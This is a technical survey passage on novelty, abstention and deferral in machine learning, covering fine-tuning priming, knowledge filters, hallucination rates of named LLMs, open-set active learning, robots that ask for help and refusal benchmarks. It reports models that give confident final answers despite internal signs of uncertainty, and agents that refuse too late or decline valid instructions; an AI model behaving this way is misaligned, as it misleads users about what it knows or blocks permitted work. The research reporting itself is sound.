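They wrote 1,320 short texts with the help of a language model, each containing one of 12 keywords. One text claims that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also used "vermilion" for human skin, sand and polluted water. The researchers call this priming and measure it as follows:

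priming score = average of (keyword's probability after training / probability before training)

The average covers prompts on the same theme as the keyword, such as "The color of sand typically is". If the probability of "vermilion" after that prompt rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100.

Priming occurred mostly when the model had given the keyword a probability below about 1 in 1,000 (roughly 10 bits of surprise) in the text it was about to learn, and there was very little priming at higher probabilities. The threshold was similar in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Even when a text appeared only once in every 20 training batches, three appearances were enough to produce this pattern.

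A surprise score is useful here because it covers one important word instead of averaging over the whole sentence, and because it predicts a side effect of training. It is still a poor test of knowledge, since it can't show whether the text is true or whether the model has already learned the fact in different wording.

The effect was much weaker on unrelated themes, so learning about vermilion changed answers about colours far more than answers about jobs. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that learning new facts mainly damages knowledge of similar old ones, though Sun and colleagues say the mechanism is still unclear. In PaLM 2, priming grew with the model's memory of the new text, but in Gemma and Llama it did not.

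They tested two ways to reduce priming. The first was to rewrite the text so that intermediate ideas lead up to the surprising word, which makes the word more probable by the time the model reaches it. On the texts that caused the most priming, this reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama. The second was to discard the largest 8% of the changes that training makes to the model's weights. In PaLM 2, this reduced priming by a median of 96%, and the model still remembered the new text.

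### Letting a knowledge test decide

As in test-time adaptation, developers who fine-tune a model more often use a flag to exclude data from training, because they want the model to learn a task or a style of answering without disturbing what it knows. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, accuracy on other known facts was 95.8% after training only on facts that passed the knowledge test, but 78.0% when the training data also included Unknown facts.

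The benefit is in accuracy rather than computing time. SliCK needs 170 runs to classify one fact, which probably takes more computation than the 5 to 10 training passes the model needs to reach its best performance. Kaplan and colleagues used a lighter version with 20 runs per question. They also found a way to avoid testing every example, which was to update only the model's attention layers, the parts that pass information between tokens. The model then learned the task but only 1% of the Unknown facts, and its accuracy on known facts stayed at 93.1%.

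A test can be too strict or too lenient, and Gekhman and colleagues' results show roughly how much harm each mistake does. A test that is too strict might keep only HighlyKnown facts and discard MaybeKnown ones. At the best stopping point, the model trained on HighlyKnown facts scored 40.5%, 3.1 points below the one trained on MaybeKnown facts. On MaybeKnown test questions, the gap was almost 10 points (60.1% against 69.9%). Training on examples the model is unsure about seems to teach it to retrieve facts it has only partly learned.

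A lenient filter would let in facts that the model barely knows. After 50 passes, training on WeaklyKnown facts gave 35.4% accuracy, compared with 43.2% for MaybeKnown facts. Stopping training early reduces that harm but doesn't help when the filter is too strict. Both comparisons use training sets drawn entirely from one category, so a filter that misplaced only a few facts would do much less harm.

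Developers can also keep the Unknown questions and replace their answers with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues did this with a training set in which half the questions were Unknown. The table gives results at the best stopping point, and its last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Training answers for Unknown questions | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
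|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real answer | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| "I don't know" | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |

Wrong answers fell by more than half, but the model also stopped giving about one in six of its right answers. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

Long answers are harder to filter because one answer may combine known and unknown facts. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes a pipeline that lists the pieces of knowledge an answer requires and removes claims that depend on knowledge the model lacks. It keeps the original wording of the rest where possible. If too little remains, it replaces the answer with a fixed statement that the model can't answer. This avoids discarding a useful answer because of one unfamiliar date, but it relies on another model to separate the claims correctly.

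*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a small Tamil language model project, planned a similar screen for facts but never produced the data for it. The project left facts to tools and retrieved passages instead, so the model looks up, for example, who currently holds a public office. Experiments by Sun and colleagues offer some support for that choice. When they put their texts in the prompt instead of training a model on them, surprising keywords were much less likely to spread into other answers.

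If the aim is to add knowledge, the rule is reversed, and the system keeps only the facts that the model lacks. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) does this in some of its experiments, discarding any fact that the original model can already state. This filter would remove few facts from its two datasets, where six models answered only 3.8% to 6.0% of a sample of questions correctly before training. It would remove a larger share of the facts that Gekhman and colleagues used, 24% of which were HighlyKnown.

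A system could use the same rule to choose which facts to write to an external memory or edit directly into a model's weights. Storing a fact the model already knows wastes some space. An unnecessary edit is riskier because it may disturb neighbouring facts. If the system skips an unknown fact because the model guessed it correctly, the model will have to guess again the next time someone asks.

### Models that guess

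A system would not need a separate knowledge test if its language model reliably answered "I don't know" when it lacked the knowledge, but current models often don't. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures models' knowledge and how often they guess. Version 1.1 has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed on the questions it did not answer correctly.

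The figures for the first four models in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). Those for the last two models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

| Model | Guessed, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
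| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

If a system relied on a model's "I don't know" to detect gaps in the model's knowledge, its miss rate would be roughly the model's hallucination rate. It would miss 59% of the gaps in GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge and 4% of those in Gemini 4 Argon's. The hallucination rate does not count false alarms, in which a model declines a question it could have answered. These refusals lower the rate, because they add to the questions not answered correctly without adding guesses, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

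A model that knows more facts isn't necessarily better at indicating when it doesn't know something. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, but it guessed on most of the questions it didn't get right. The lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a small model. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly and guessed wrong on about 5%, compared with 48% and about 2% for Argon.

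A model with a high rate may still have an internal signal of its ignorance, because what it does when uncertain depends on its training. A model trained always to answer may do so even when its activations, or disagreement between its samples, would reveal the uncertainty. Kaplan and colleagues point to several studies in which models gave a wrong answer although their internal activity contained the right one.

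The "I don't know" experiment also suggests that such a signal exists. Its test questions were about facts that did not appear in the fine-tuning data, so the model could not have memorised which ones to decline. If it had declined at random, its accuracy on the remaining questions would have stayed near 43%, but it rose to 61.8%, so the model must have used some information related to what it knew. Part of that information may have been the type of question, since some kinds of fact are harder than others. A stricter test would check whether, among questions of the same type, the model still declines the ones it would have answered wrongly.

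## Asking people about flagged inputs

A system that can't identify an input can ask a person, but people have time to label only a small share of what a camera records. In active learning, the system chooses which inputs to have labelled within a fixed budget. It usually works in rounds, sending people a batch of inputs, retraining on their answers, then choosing the next batch.

Open-set active learning drops standard active learning's assumption that every unlabelled input belongs to a known class. *Active Learning for Open-set Annotation* (Ning, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sports classifier whose developers take images from a photo-sharing platform. Many of the platform's pictures show cats, pianos and other things unrelated to sport.

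### Purity and informativeness

Active learning often selects the inputs with the least certain predictions, because labeling them should improve the model the most. But inputs from outside the model's classes also tend to produce uncertain predictions. In most of Ning and colleagues' tests, selecting images by uncertainty worked worse than selecting them at random.

Park, Shin and colleagues (2022) call this the purity-informativeness dilemma in *Meta-Query-Net*. Purity is the share of queried inputs that belong to known classes, and informativeness is how much an input's label would improve the classifier. Suppose a budget covers 100 labels and the aim is only to classify known species better. An easy photograph of a known species is worth 1 point, a hard one is worth 3, and a photograph of anything else is worth nothing.

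| Illustration: 100 queries | Known species | Anything else | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most familiar-looking photographs | 90 (easy) | 10 | 90 |
| Least certain photographs, few new species about | 40 (hard) | 60 | 120 |
| Least certain photographs, many new species about | 20 (hard) | 80 | 60 |

The uncertain photographs are the better choice if more than 30 of them show known species. The balance also changes during training, because easy photographs teach a good classifier very little. On ImageNet, Park and colleagues found that a method focused on purity did better in the early rounds and one focused on informativeness did better in the later rounds. This change happened later in training when the pool contained more new classes.

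### Three selection methods

LfOSA, the method of Ning and colleagues, aims for purity:

1. Train a detector with one output for each known class and one for "unknown". Its training data include the images that people rejected in earlier rounds.
2. Set aside the images that the detector labels "unknown", and group the others by predicted class.
3. Fit two bell-shaped curves to the highest logits in each group. Images that probably belong to the upper curve are the likeliest to be known.
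4. Send the 1,500 likeliest images to people.
5. Train a separate classifier on the images that turn out to show known classes.

In a CIFAR-10 test with two known classes, purity fell to 20% in the tenth round. By then LfOSA had found 96.7% of the known images, so too few remained to fill a batch of 1,500. Low purity can therefore mean that the search is nearly complete.

MQ-Net, the method of Park and colleagues, learns how to balance the two aims:

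1. Give each image a purity score from a novelty detector and an informativeness score, which is a prediction of the classifier's loss on that image.
2. Combine the scores with a small neural network. Its weights can't be negative, so an image that scores higher on both counts always ranks higher overall.
3. Ask people to label the top-ranked images.
4. Retrain the small network on their answers. It learns to rank known images by the classifier's actual loss and to put all other images last.
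5. Use the retrained network to choose the next batch.

The next table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-10 with four known classes, after ten rounds with a budget of 500 labels each.

| Selection method | 10% of pool new | 60% of pool new |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 89.83% | 85.64% |
| Least certain | 92.83% | 85.43% |
| CCAL, which favours purity | 90.55% | 87.49% |
| MQ-Net | 93.10% | 89.51% |

These figures are based on every label costing the same, but an expert may take longer to identify an unfamiliar animal. In a test where 40% of the pool was new, Park and colleagues made labels for new inputs four times as expensive. MQ-Net's accuracy fell from 91.48% to 87.36%, almost level with CCAL at 87.25%.

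Zong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Unknowns*, introduced E²OAL, which also learns from the images that people reject:

1. People give each queried image a known class name or the answer "unknown".
2. Cluster all the labelled images by their CLIP features, choosing the number of clusters that best reproduces the known classes. Clusters of unknown images become stand-in classes.
3. Train a classifier with two sets of outputs, one for the known classes only and one that also covers the stand-ins.
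4. Score purity as the highest known-class logit minus the highest stand-in logit.
5. Build a pool of likely known images, aiming for 60% purity in the batch. If the last batch missed its target by 10 points, aim 10 points higher.
6. Query the 1,500 images in the pool about which the classifier is moderately unsure.

Zong and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-100 with ten rounds of 1,500 queries. The table gives final accuracy on the known classes.

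| Selection method | 20 known classes | 30 known classes | 40 known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.45% | 58.48% | 55.48% |
| Least certain | 62.25% | 53.52% | 50.83% |
| LfOSA | 70.32% | 62.49% | 58.49% |
| MQ-Net | 63.70% | 53.52% | 55.44% |
| E²OAL | 82.20% | 72.10% | 67.98% |

MQ-Net did no better than random selection here, although it had the highest accuracy in its own paper. Zong and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate purity estimates. Their pools also contained more new classes than most of the pools Park and colleagues used.

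E²OAL kept purity close to its 60% target, but varying the target from 40% to 70% changed final accuracy by less than 1.5 points. The large labeling budget may partly explain this. With 20 known classes, the pool held only 9,200 images from those classes, and 15,000 queries at 60% purity would label 9,000 of them. The target may matter more for a camera project that can collect only a few hundred labels.

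### Asking about new classes on purpose

Most open-set active learning methods treat a query about a new class as a waste of money. *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* (2026), for example, filters out likely unknowns before it chooses what to query. An open-world learner needs some of those labels, because it can't learn the name of a new class, such as "leopard", without them.

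Labels for unknown images can improve the recognition of known classes. With 30 known classes, E²OAL reached 67.54% when its classifier ignored the rejected images, 70.73% when it treated them as one class, and 72.10% when it divided them into stand-in classes. *LEGO-Learn* (2024) describes a method called PAL that deliberately queries some likely unknowns in each round, which improves both the classifier and the detector.

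The change in the selection rule can be written as a change in what each answer is worth:

value of a query = P(known) × v_known + P(wanted new class) × v_new

Ordinary open-set active learning sets v_new to zero. Suppose one photograph has a 95% chance of showing an easy known species, worth 1 point. A second has a 30% chance of showing a hard known species, worth 3 points, and a 50% chance of showing a leopard, which the system doesn't know. If v_new is zero, the photographs score 0.95 and 0.90, so the system asks about the first. If v_new is 3, the second scores 2.4, so the system asks about that one instead.

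This rule requires the system to tell wanted new classes from unwanted ones. Schmidt, Schenk and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Filtering and Data Discovery Active Learning*, built a method called Joda to do this:

1. Train the classifier on the known classes, and train it to be unsure about images that people have rejected as unwanted.
2. Filter out images with high energy, using the threshold that best separates wanted from unwanted images among those already labelled.
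3. Query the remaining images that fit the known classes least clearly, with a preference for classes that have few labels.
4. Add a new class once people have labelled enough examples. On CIFAR-100 the minimum was 50, and each round had 2,500 queries.

Joda discovered new classes faster than the other methods, and in eight of ten dataset combinations almost none of its queries went to unwanted images. LfOSA also avoided unwanted images well, but it discovered fewer classes because its filter selects for known classes and so tends to exclude new ones, such as leopards, along with the unwanted images.

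Schmidt and colleagues assume that wanted classes resemble the known ones and unwanted images don't. Their unwanted images included random noise, handwritten digits and scenes. One harder set contained other ImageNet classes, but added motion blur may have made these easier to filter out. The assumption may not hold in the field, where an ecologist might want leopards but not village dogs that resemble the park's wild dogs.

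### The limits of human answers

These experiments use the datasets' labels in place of a person, so every answer is immediate and matches the reference label. *FunnelAL* (2026), which tests ways of finding a single rare class, describes this perfect annotator as standard practice, but also includes a test with a simulated annotator who makes mistakes.

Even a low rate of reviewer error can put many wrong examples in a rare class. In the earlier illustration, the detector flagged 60 leopards and 495 photographs of known species. Suppose a reviewer labels every leopard correctly but mistakes 4% of the known animals for leopards. That adds about 20 wrong photographs to the new leopard class, which is a quarter of its total.

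Reviewers can't classify some images even after careful inspection. Rozumnyi and colleagues, for example, could not decide on more than a third of their ImageNet candidates. Forcing reviewers to choose a class in such cases would produce some wrong labels, so the system should let them answer "can't tell".

People may also disagree about how specific a class should be. One reviewer might write "leopard", another "big cat" and a third "leopard cub", and a system that takes these names literally would learn three overlapping classes. Liu and colleagues describe a learner whose "animal" class contains dogs and chickens, and people can add a tiger to that class even though the learner has never seen one. E²OAL has a related difficulty when it estimates the number of classes, because people can divide CIFAR-100 into 20 broad categories or 100 narrow ones. It helps to record the most specific name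 people can give, because merging two classes later is easier than splitting one.

Answering also takes time. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) report in *Robots That Ask For Help* that labelling 400 one-step robot scenarios took about 1.5 hours, or 13.5 seconds each. Scenarios with several steps took 36 seconds each on average. At 13.5 seconds per answer, the 15,000 queries in Zong and colleagues' tests would take 56 hours.

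Waiting for a reviewer causes a further delay. Suppose a ranger collects the camera's memory card every 30 days. At 100 photographs a day, with leopards in 1% of them, the card holds 30 leopard photographs before anyone has named the species. The detector has flagged about 167 photographs, of which 18 show leopards. After dozens of zebras, the ranger may start to skim. If the ranger then misses half of the flagged leopard photographs, only 9 of the 30 get the right label. Lowering the detector's threshold to catch more leopards would also give the ranger more zebras to look through, which could make the skimming worse.

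### Robots that ask for help

A robot may need an answer before it can act. Ren and colleagues' system, KnowNo, uses a language model to plan and asks a person when more than one action seems plausible. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, it works like this:

1. The language model writes four possible actions, such as using the plastic bowl or the metal one. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
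2. The language model gives each option a probability.
3. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases to control how often a set of options leaves out the right one. The researchers collect N scenarios with known correct actions and give each a score of 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the correct action. To include the right action at least 85% of the time, they sort the scores and take the one at position ⌈0.85(N + 1)⌉, rounding up. With 400 scenarios, this is the 341st smallest. If that score is 0.8, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. (Ren and colleagues make the threshold slightly stricter, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of possible calibration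 sets.)

The robot chooses the correct action if it is the only option left, and the person chooses it if there are several. The plan can fail only when the set leaves out the correct action, so it succeeds in at least 85% of scenarios. This holds even if the language model's probabilities are inaccurate, though a less accurate model leads to more questions. In simulated kitchen tests, switching from PaLM-2L to GPT-3.5 kept plan success at 87% but raised the share of cases in which the robot asked for help from 67% to 86%.

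The next table shows results with real robots.

| Task | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Help requested | Completed without any help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food in several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials | 38% |
| Moving objects in an office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials | 51% |

Help roughly doubled the success rate in the sorting task, but the robot worked without interruption in only 8% of trials. *AmbiK* (2025) retested KnowNo on its original dataset with a target of 80%. KnowNo asked for help in 85% of cases and succeeded in 79%. Two other methods asked in only 31% and 27% of cases, but succeeded in just 17% and 14%.

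In the kitchen, the robot missed its target of completing 85% of tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out its plans, that the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly, and that people answer faithfully. It also holds only on average across all scenarios, so a robot could fail at every task involving a rare kind of object and still meet its target.

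*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the calibration scenarios and later ones are exchangeable. An object unlike anything in the calibration scenarios can break that assumption, so the guarantee covers ambiguous instructions in familiar surroundings but not situations that contain something new.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Its system, UPS, samples ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model then compares these descriptions with the instruction, and conformal prediction produces a set of acceptable options, which can include "none of the above". If the set contains one movement, the robot performs it. If it contains several options, the robot asks a question. If it contains only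 "none of the above", a person takes over the controls, and the robot learns from the correction.

The researchers compared UPS with two other ways of collecting corrections. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and steps in when necessary. EnsembleDAgger requests help when several versions of the robot's controller disagree. The table gives the average share of each task's steps that needed human input.

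| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Inserting a block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Simulated nut and peg | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

These figures don't fully measure human effort. Each question counts as one step however long the person takes to answer, and the time people spend watching the robot under HG-DAgger isn't counted.

Learning from a correction changes which movements the robot proposes, so Yuan and colleagues recalibrate the system afterwards. The rule for when to ask a person can become outdated when the model behind it learns, just as a camera's novelty detector can.

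Uncertainty alone also doesn't show whether a person can help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a robot that estimates how well it would do alone and with assistance, taking the operator's expertise into account. It asks for help only when that is likely to improve the outcome, so it may keep trying alone if the operator is unlikely to solve the problem.

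## Whether to learn, defer or refuse

A flagged input calls for two decisions. The system has to respond to it now, by answering, deferring to a person or refusing. The system or its designers also have to decide whether to learn from the input later, store it or discard it. People often merge the two, but any response can go with any update:

| Illustration | Learn | Store | Discard |
|---|---|---|---|
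| Answer | A zebra in fog that gets the right label with low confidence | A known animal far from its usual range | A clear photograph of a zebra |
| Defer | A leopard that a ranger names | A blurred cat that the ranger can't name | A plastic bag that the ranger recognises |
| Refuse | A leopard that completes a group of 20 | The first leopard, when there is nobody to ask | Television static |

A system usually has to respond to a novel input within a limited time, and can learn from it later. For example, a self-driving car has to slow down at once for an object it can't identify, but it can learn to recognise the object days later.

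### The argument for automatic learning

Each of the four steps in the argument for learning from every flagged input has counterexamples. The steps are that the input is new, that the model will therefore get it wrong, that learning would correct the error, and that the correction is worth making.

A flagged input may not be new. In the earlier camera example, only 11% of flags showed a new species. However, a better trigger, such as waiting for a group of similar photographs, can remove most false alarms, but not repeated ones, such as a week of zebras photographed in fog.

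A new input also doesn't always cause an error. A classifier is always wrong about a class for which it has no label, but it may still recognise a known class with a new appearance, such as a cat in an overexposed photograph. Novelty often does no harm to agents either. In CartPole, changes in gravity and pole length did not reduce the performance of an agent that did not learn.

Learning cannot correct every error. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose dog is prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give the dog. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the question leaves out and no training could supply. Training could only change how the model responds to incomplete questions, for example by teaching it to ask for the weight.

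Finally, the correction may not be worth making. The hotel robot that Liu and colleagues describe should ignore unfamiliar inanimate objects, because it will never have to greet one. In other cases, it may not be clear at first which novelties will matter. A leopard passing through looks the same as the first of a resident population. This uncertainty is a good reason to store the photograph, but not to retrain the model on it the same night.

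### What a flag is worth

The last step depends on numbers. Suppose that learning a real novelty gains 10 points, learning a false one loses 5, and asking a person costs 0.5. If a share p of flags is right, the average values per flag are:

automatic learning = 10p − 5(1 − p)

asking first = 10p − 0.5

The table applies these formulas to three detectors. The first two columns come from the earlier base-rate example, where new species appear in 1% and 0.1% of photographs.

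| Illustration | 11% of flags right | 1.2% of flags right | 95% of flags right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn automatically | −3.4 | −4.8 | +9.25 |
| Ask, then learn if the flag is right | +0.6 | −0.4 | +9.0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Automatic learning breaks even when 15p = 5, so one third of the flags must be right. The camera in the first column would reach that share if its false alarms fell from 495 to 120, but asking would still be better. With these figures, doing nothing is best when fewer than 5% of flags are right, asking is best between 5% and 90%, and automatic learning is best above 90%.

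These figures hold only if the reviewer never makes a mistake. If the reviewer mistook 4% of the known animals for new species, the value of asking in the first column would fall from about 0.6 to 0.4.

The formulas also give every correct flag the full 10 points, although the tenth leopard is less informative than the first. If only the first leopard counts, a person has to answer about nine questions on average to find it in the first column. That subtracts 4.6 points, so asking is still worthwhile. In the second column, finding it takes about 84 questions and subtracts 42 points.

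### Rules for rejecting and deferring

When wrong answers and rejections each carry a penalty, the best policy is Chow's rule, which rejects an input if the chance that the model's best answer is wrong exceeds a threshold set by the penalty for rejecting. Selective classification instead fixes the share of inputs a model may reject and minimizes errors on the rest.

Chow's rule assumes that every input belongs to a known class. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule when some inputs are new. It rejects an input x when:

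(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − max P_in(y|x)) + c_out × P_out(x)/P_in(x) > c_in

Here, c_in is the weight on rejecting a known input, c_out is the weight on accepting a new one, and the remaining weight is on mislabelling a known input. These weights also reflect how common new inputs are. The first term measures uncertainty between the known labels. The second measures how much more typical the input is of new data than of known data. Setting c_out to zero gives Chow's rule, and setting c_in + c_out to 1 gives a pure novelty detector.

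The next table applies both rules to the photographs from the three-class example, with c_in = 0.1 and c_out = 0.3. The density ratios P_out/P_in are invented. Chow's rule rejects when the chance of error exceeds 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

| Illustration | Chance of error among known labels | Density ratio | Left side of the full rule | Full rule | Chow's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra in daylight | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.003 | Answer | Answer |
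| Zebra at dusk | 0.501 | 0.1 | 0.33 | Reject | Reject |
| Leopard | 0.009 | 2 | 0.61 | Reject | Answer |

The full rule rejects both the zebra at dusk and the leopard, but only the leopard needs a new class, so a rejection rule isn't enough to decide what to learn.

In practice, nobody knows the density of new inputs, so Narasimhan and colleagues offer two approximations. One combines existing uncertainty and novelty scores and needs only known data. The other also trains on an unlabelled mixture of known and new inputs.

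They also explain why a confidence threshold can fail badly. Suppose an ideal model of all species would give a photograph a 90% chance of showing a leopard, 9% a serval and 1% a zebra. A classifier with no leopard label rescales the last two chances to total 100%, so it reports 90% confidence in "serval". For another photograph, which is equally likely to show a serval or a zebra and can't show a leopard, it reports 50% confidence in each. With a threshold of 80%, the classifier labels the first photograph and rejects the second, the reverse of what a novelty detector should do. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that for some combinations of classes, no fixed confidence threshold makes the best decisions.

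These rules assign rejection a fixed penalty, whoever handles the input next. Learning to defer also considers how accurate that person is. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier and a rejector using samples of an expert's decisions. If a mistake is equally bad whoever makes it, the best policy is to defer when the expert is more likely than the classifier to be right. For example, a classifier that gives its answer a 70% probability of being correct should defer to a ranger who identifies 95% of cats correctly, but not on small antelopes if the ranger identifies only 60% of those correctly.

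Counting mistakes directly gives a poor training signal, because the count changes in jumps. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smooth substitute that generalises cross-entropy and, with enough data, leads to the same best policy as minimising the count itself. Later researchers extended the approach to several experts. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), many of these substitutes can fail to find a perfect policy even when the chosen family of models contains one.

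Learning to defer doesn't remove the need for novelty detection. If the ranger's past decisions cover only known species, they don't show how well the ranger identifies a new species, such as leopards, or when the classifier has encountered one.

### Detecting errors instead of novelty

Guérin and colleagues want monitors to flag the model's errors instead of new inputs. They also measured what share of those errors their simulated perfect novelty detector caught. In 18 tests with new classes, the median share was below 93%, because the detector accepted every known image that the classifier got wrong. It caught a smaller share in tests with altered appearances or deliberate attacks.

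The gap can be much larger when new inputs are rare. Suppose a camera mislabels 3% of its 9,900 photographs of known species and all 100 of its photographs of leopards, a new species. A perfect novelty detector would catch only the 100 leopard errors out of 397, or about 25%.

The choice of target also affects which monitor looks best. Of the six monitors that Guérin and colleagues compared, Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors, but it did not similarly stand out at detecting novelty. Monitors like this one learn what is normal from the training images. When the researchers left out the images that the classifier mislabelled, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors, up from 75%, and the share of its flags that were right barely changed.

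Error detection is a better basis than novelty detection for deciding whether to answer, because users need protection from wrong answers whatever the cause. But the right update depends on the cause. A model that misclassifies a zebra, which it was trained to recognise, needs more zebra photographs, but it needs a new output class for a leopard if it was never trained on leopards. An open-world learner therefore needs both error detection and novelty detection.

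### How well language models refuse

Language models face the same choice when a question has no good answer. Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 datasets with over 35,000 such questions, including ones with false premises, missing details or no known answer. They measured how often each of 20 models avoided a definite answer.

Size made almost no difference to abstention in Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Training for reasoning made abstention worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models had internal information about whether a problem was solvable but failed to abstain. In such cases, a better detector would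 help little unless the model's response also changed.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in later open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, but kept reasoning afterwards. Training that penalised reasoning beyond that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also found that scale and standard training do not automatically produce reliable refusal, but that a model with only 3 billion parameters could learn it.

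Scoring helps explain why models guess. If only correct answers earn points, a guess can't do worse than a refusal. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) re-scored eight older models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. All eight scored below 0, the score a system would get by refusing every question. The best, o1-preview, got 42.7% right and 48.1% wrong, for a score of −5.4.

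Newer models do much better on a similar measure. When Artificial Analysis launched its knowledge benchmark in November 2025, only three models scored above zero (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Gemini 4 Carbon later scored 54 on a revised set of questions (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported that when OpenAI's models didn't know an answer, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed 92% of the time and GPT-6 Astra guessed about half the time.

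Developers can also account for the consequences of errors in the training reward. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for success, c for a safe fallback and 0 for an error. The model can fall back by refusing, handing the problem to another model or restoring a database to an earlier state. If the model has a probability p of solving a problem, its expected reward for an attempt is p, so it should fall back when p is below c.

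Standard training with these rewards sometimes produced a model that always fell back. Once a model almost never attempts a problem, it gets almost no signal that an attempt could succeed. Arora and colleagues instead maximise:

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, so a model that maximizes the formula never stops trying completely. Suppose c is 0.8, the model has a 10% chance of solving a problem, and it can choose only how often to try. The formula is highest when the model tries (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.1), or about 22%, of the time.

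On problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and reduced successes by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must have declined at least 73% of the problems, so this setting suits users for whom a wrong answer is much worse than none. In Minesweeper, a fallback reward cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0% and raised wins from 67.4% to 77.4%.

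A model can abstain often without abstaining more when every answer offered is wrong. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with an option to abstain. They then replaced the correct answer with another wrong one. Before the change, abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. The change raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

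As a detector of missing answers, ChatGPT Astra would catch 74% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 63%. This measure is harsh, because a model that doesn't know the answer may sensibly abstain even when the right option is there. Evaluators can also use invented terms to test how a model handles unfamiliar topics. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that a model's behaviour with non-existent concepts is a good guide to its behaviour with rare real ones.

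Agents need to be able to stop before they act. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), GPT 5.4 Mini declined only about 12% of the robot instructions that it should have declined. A defensive prompt raised this to 82%, but the measure doesn't count instructions that were wrongly declined, so a robot that declined every instruction would score 100%.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by pairing each task that an agent should refuse with a nearly identical one that it should carry out. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Acting at random would succeed in at most 25%. Some agents refused too late. One cancelled a flight before discovering that the requested replacement was unavailable.

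### Updates that can be undone

The example assumes that a false update loses 5 points. If designers could find and reverse the update, limiting the total loss to 1 point, automatic learning would break even when one flag in 11 was right. With the detector whose flags are right 11% of the time, the average value of automatic learning would rise from −3.4 to +0.2. That would be better than doing nothing, but still worse than asking, at +0.6.

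How easily a mistake can be reversed depends on where the system keeps what it learns:

| Method | What changes | How to undo a mistake | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| External memory | Stored notes or examples | Delete the entry | The system has to find the entry each time it needs it |
| Quarantined copy | A second model that is not yet in use | Delete the copy | Someone has to test the copy before it replaces the original |
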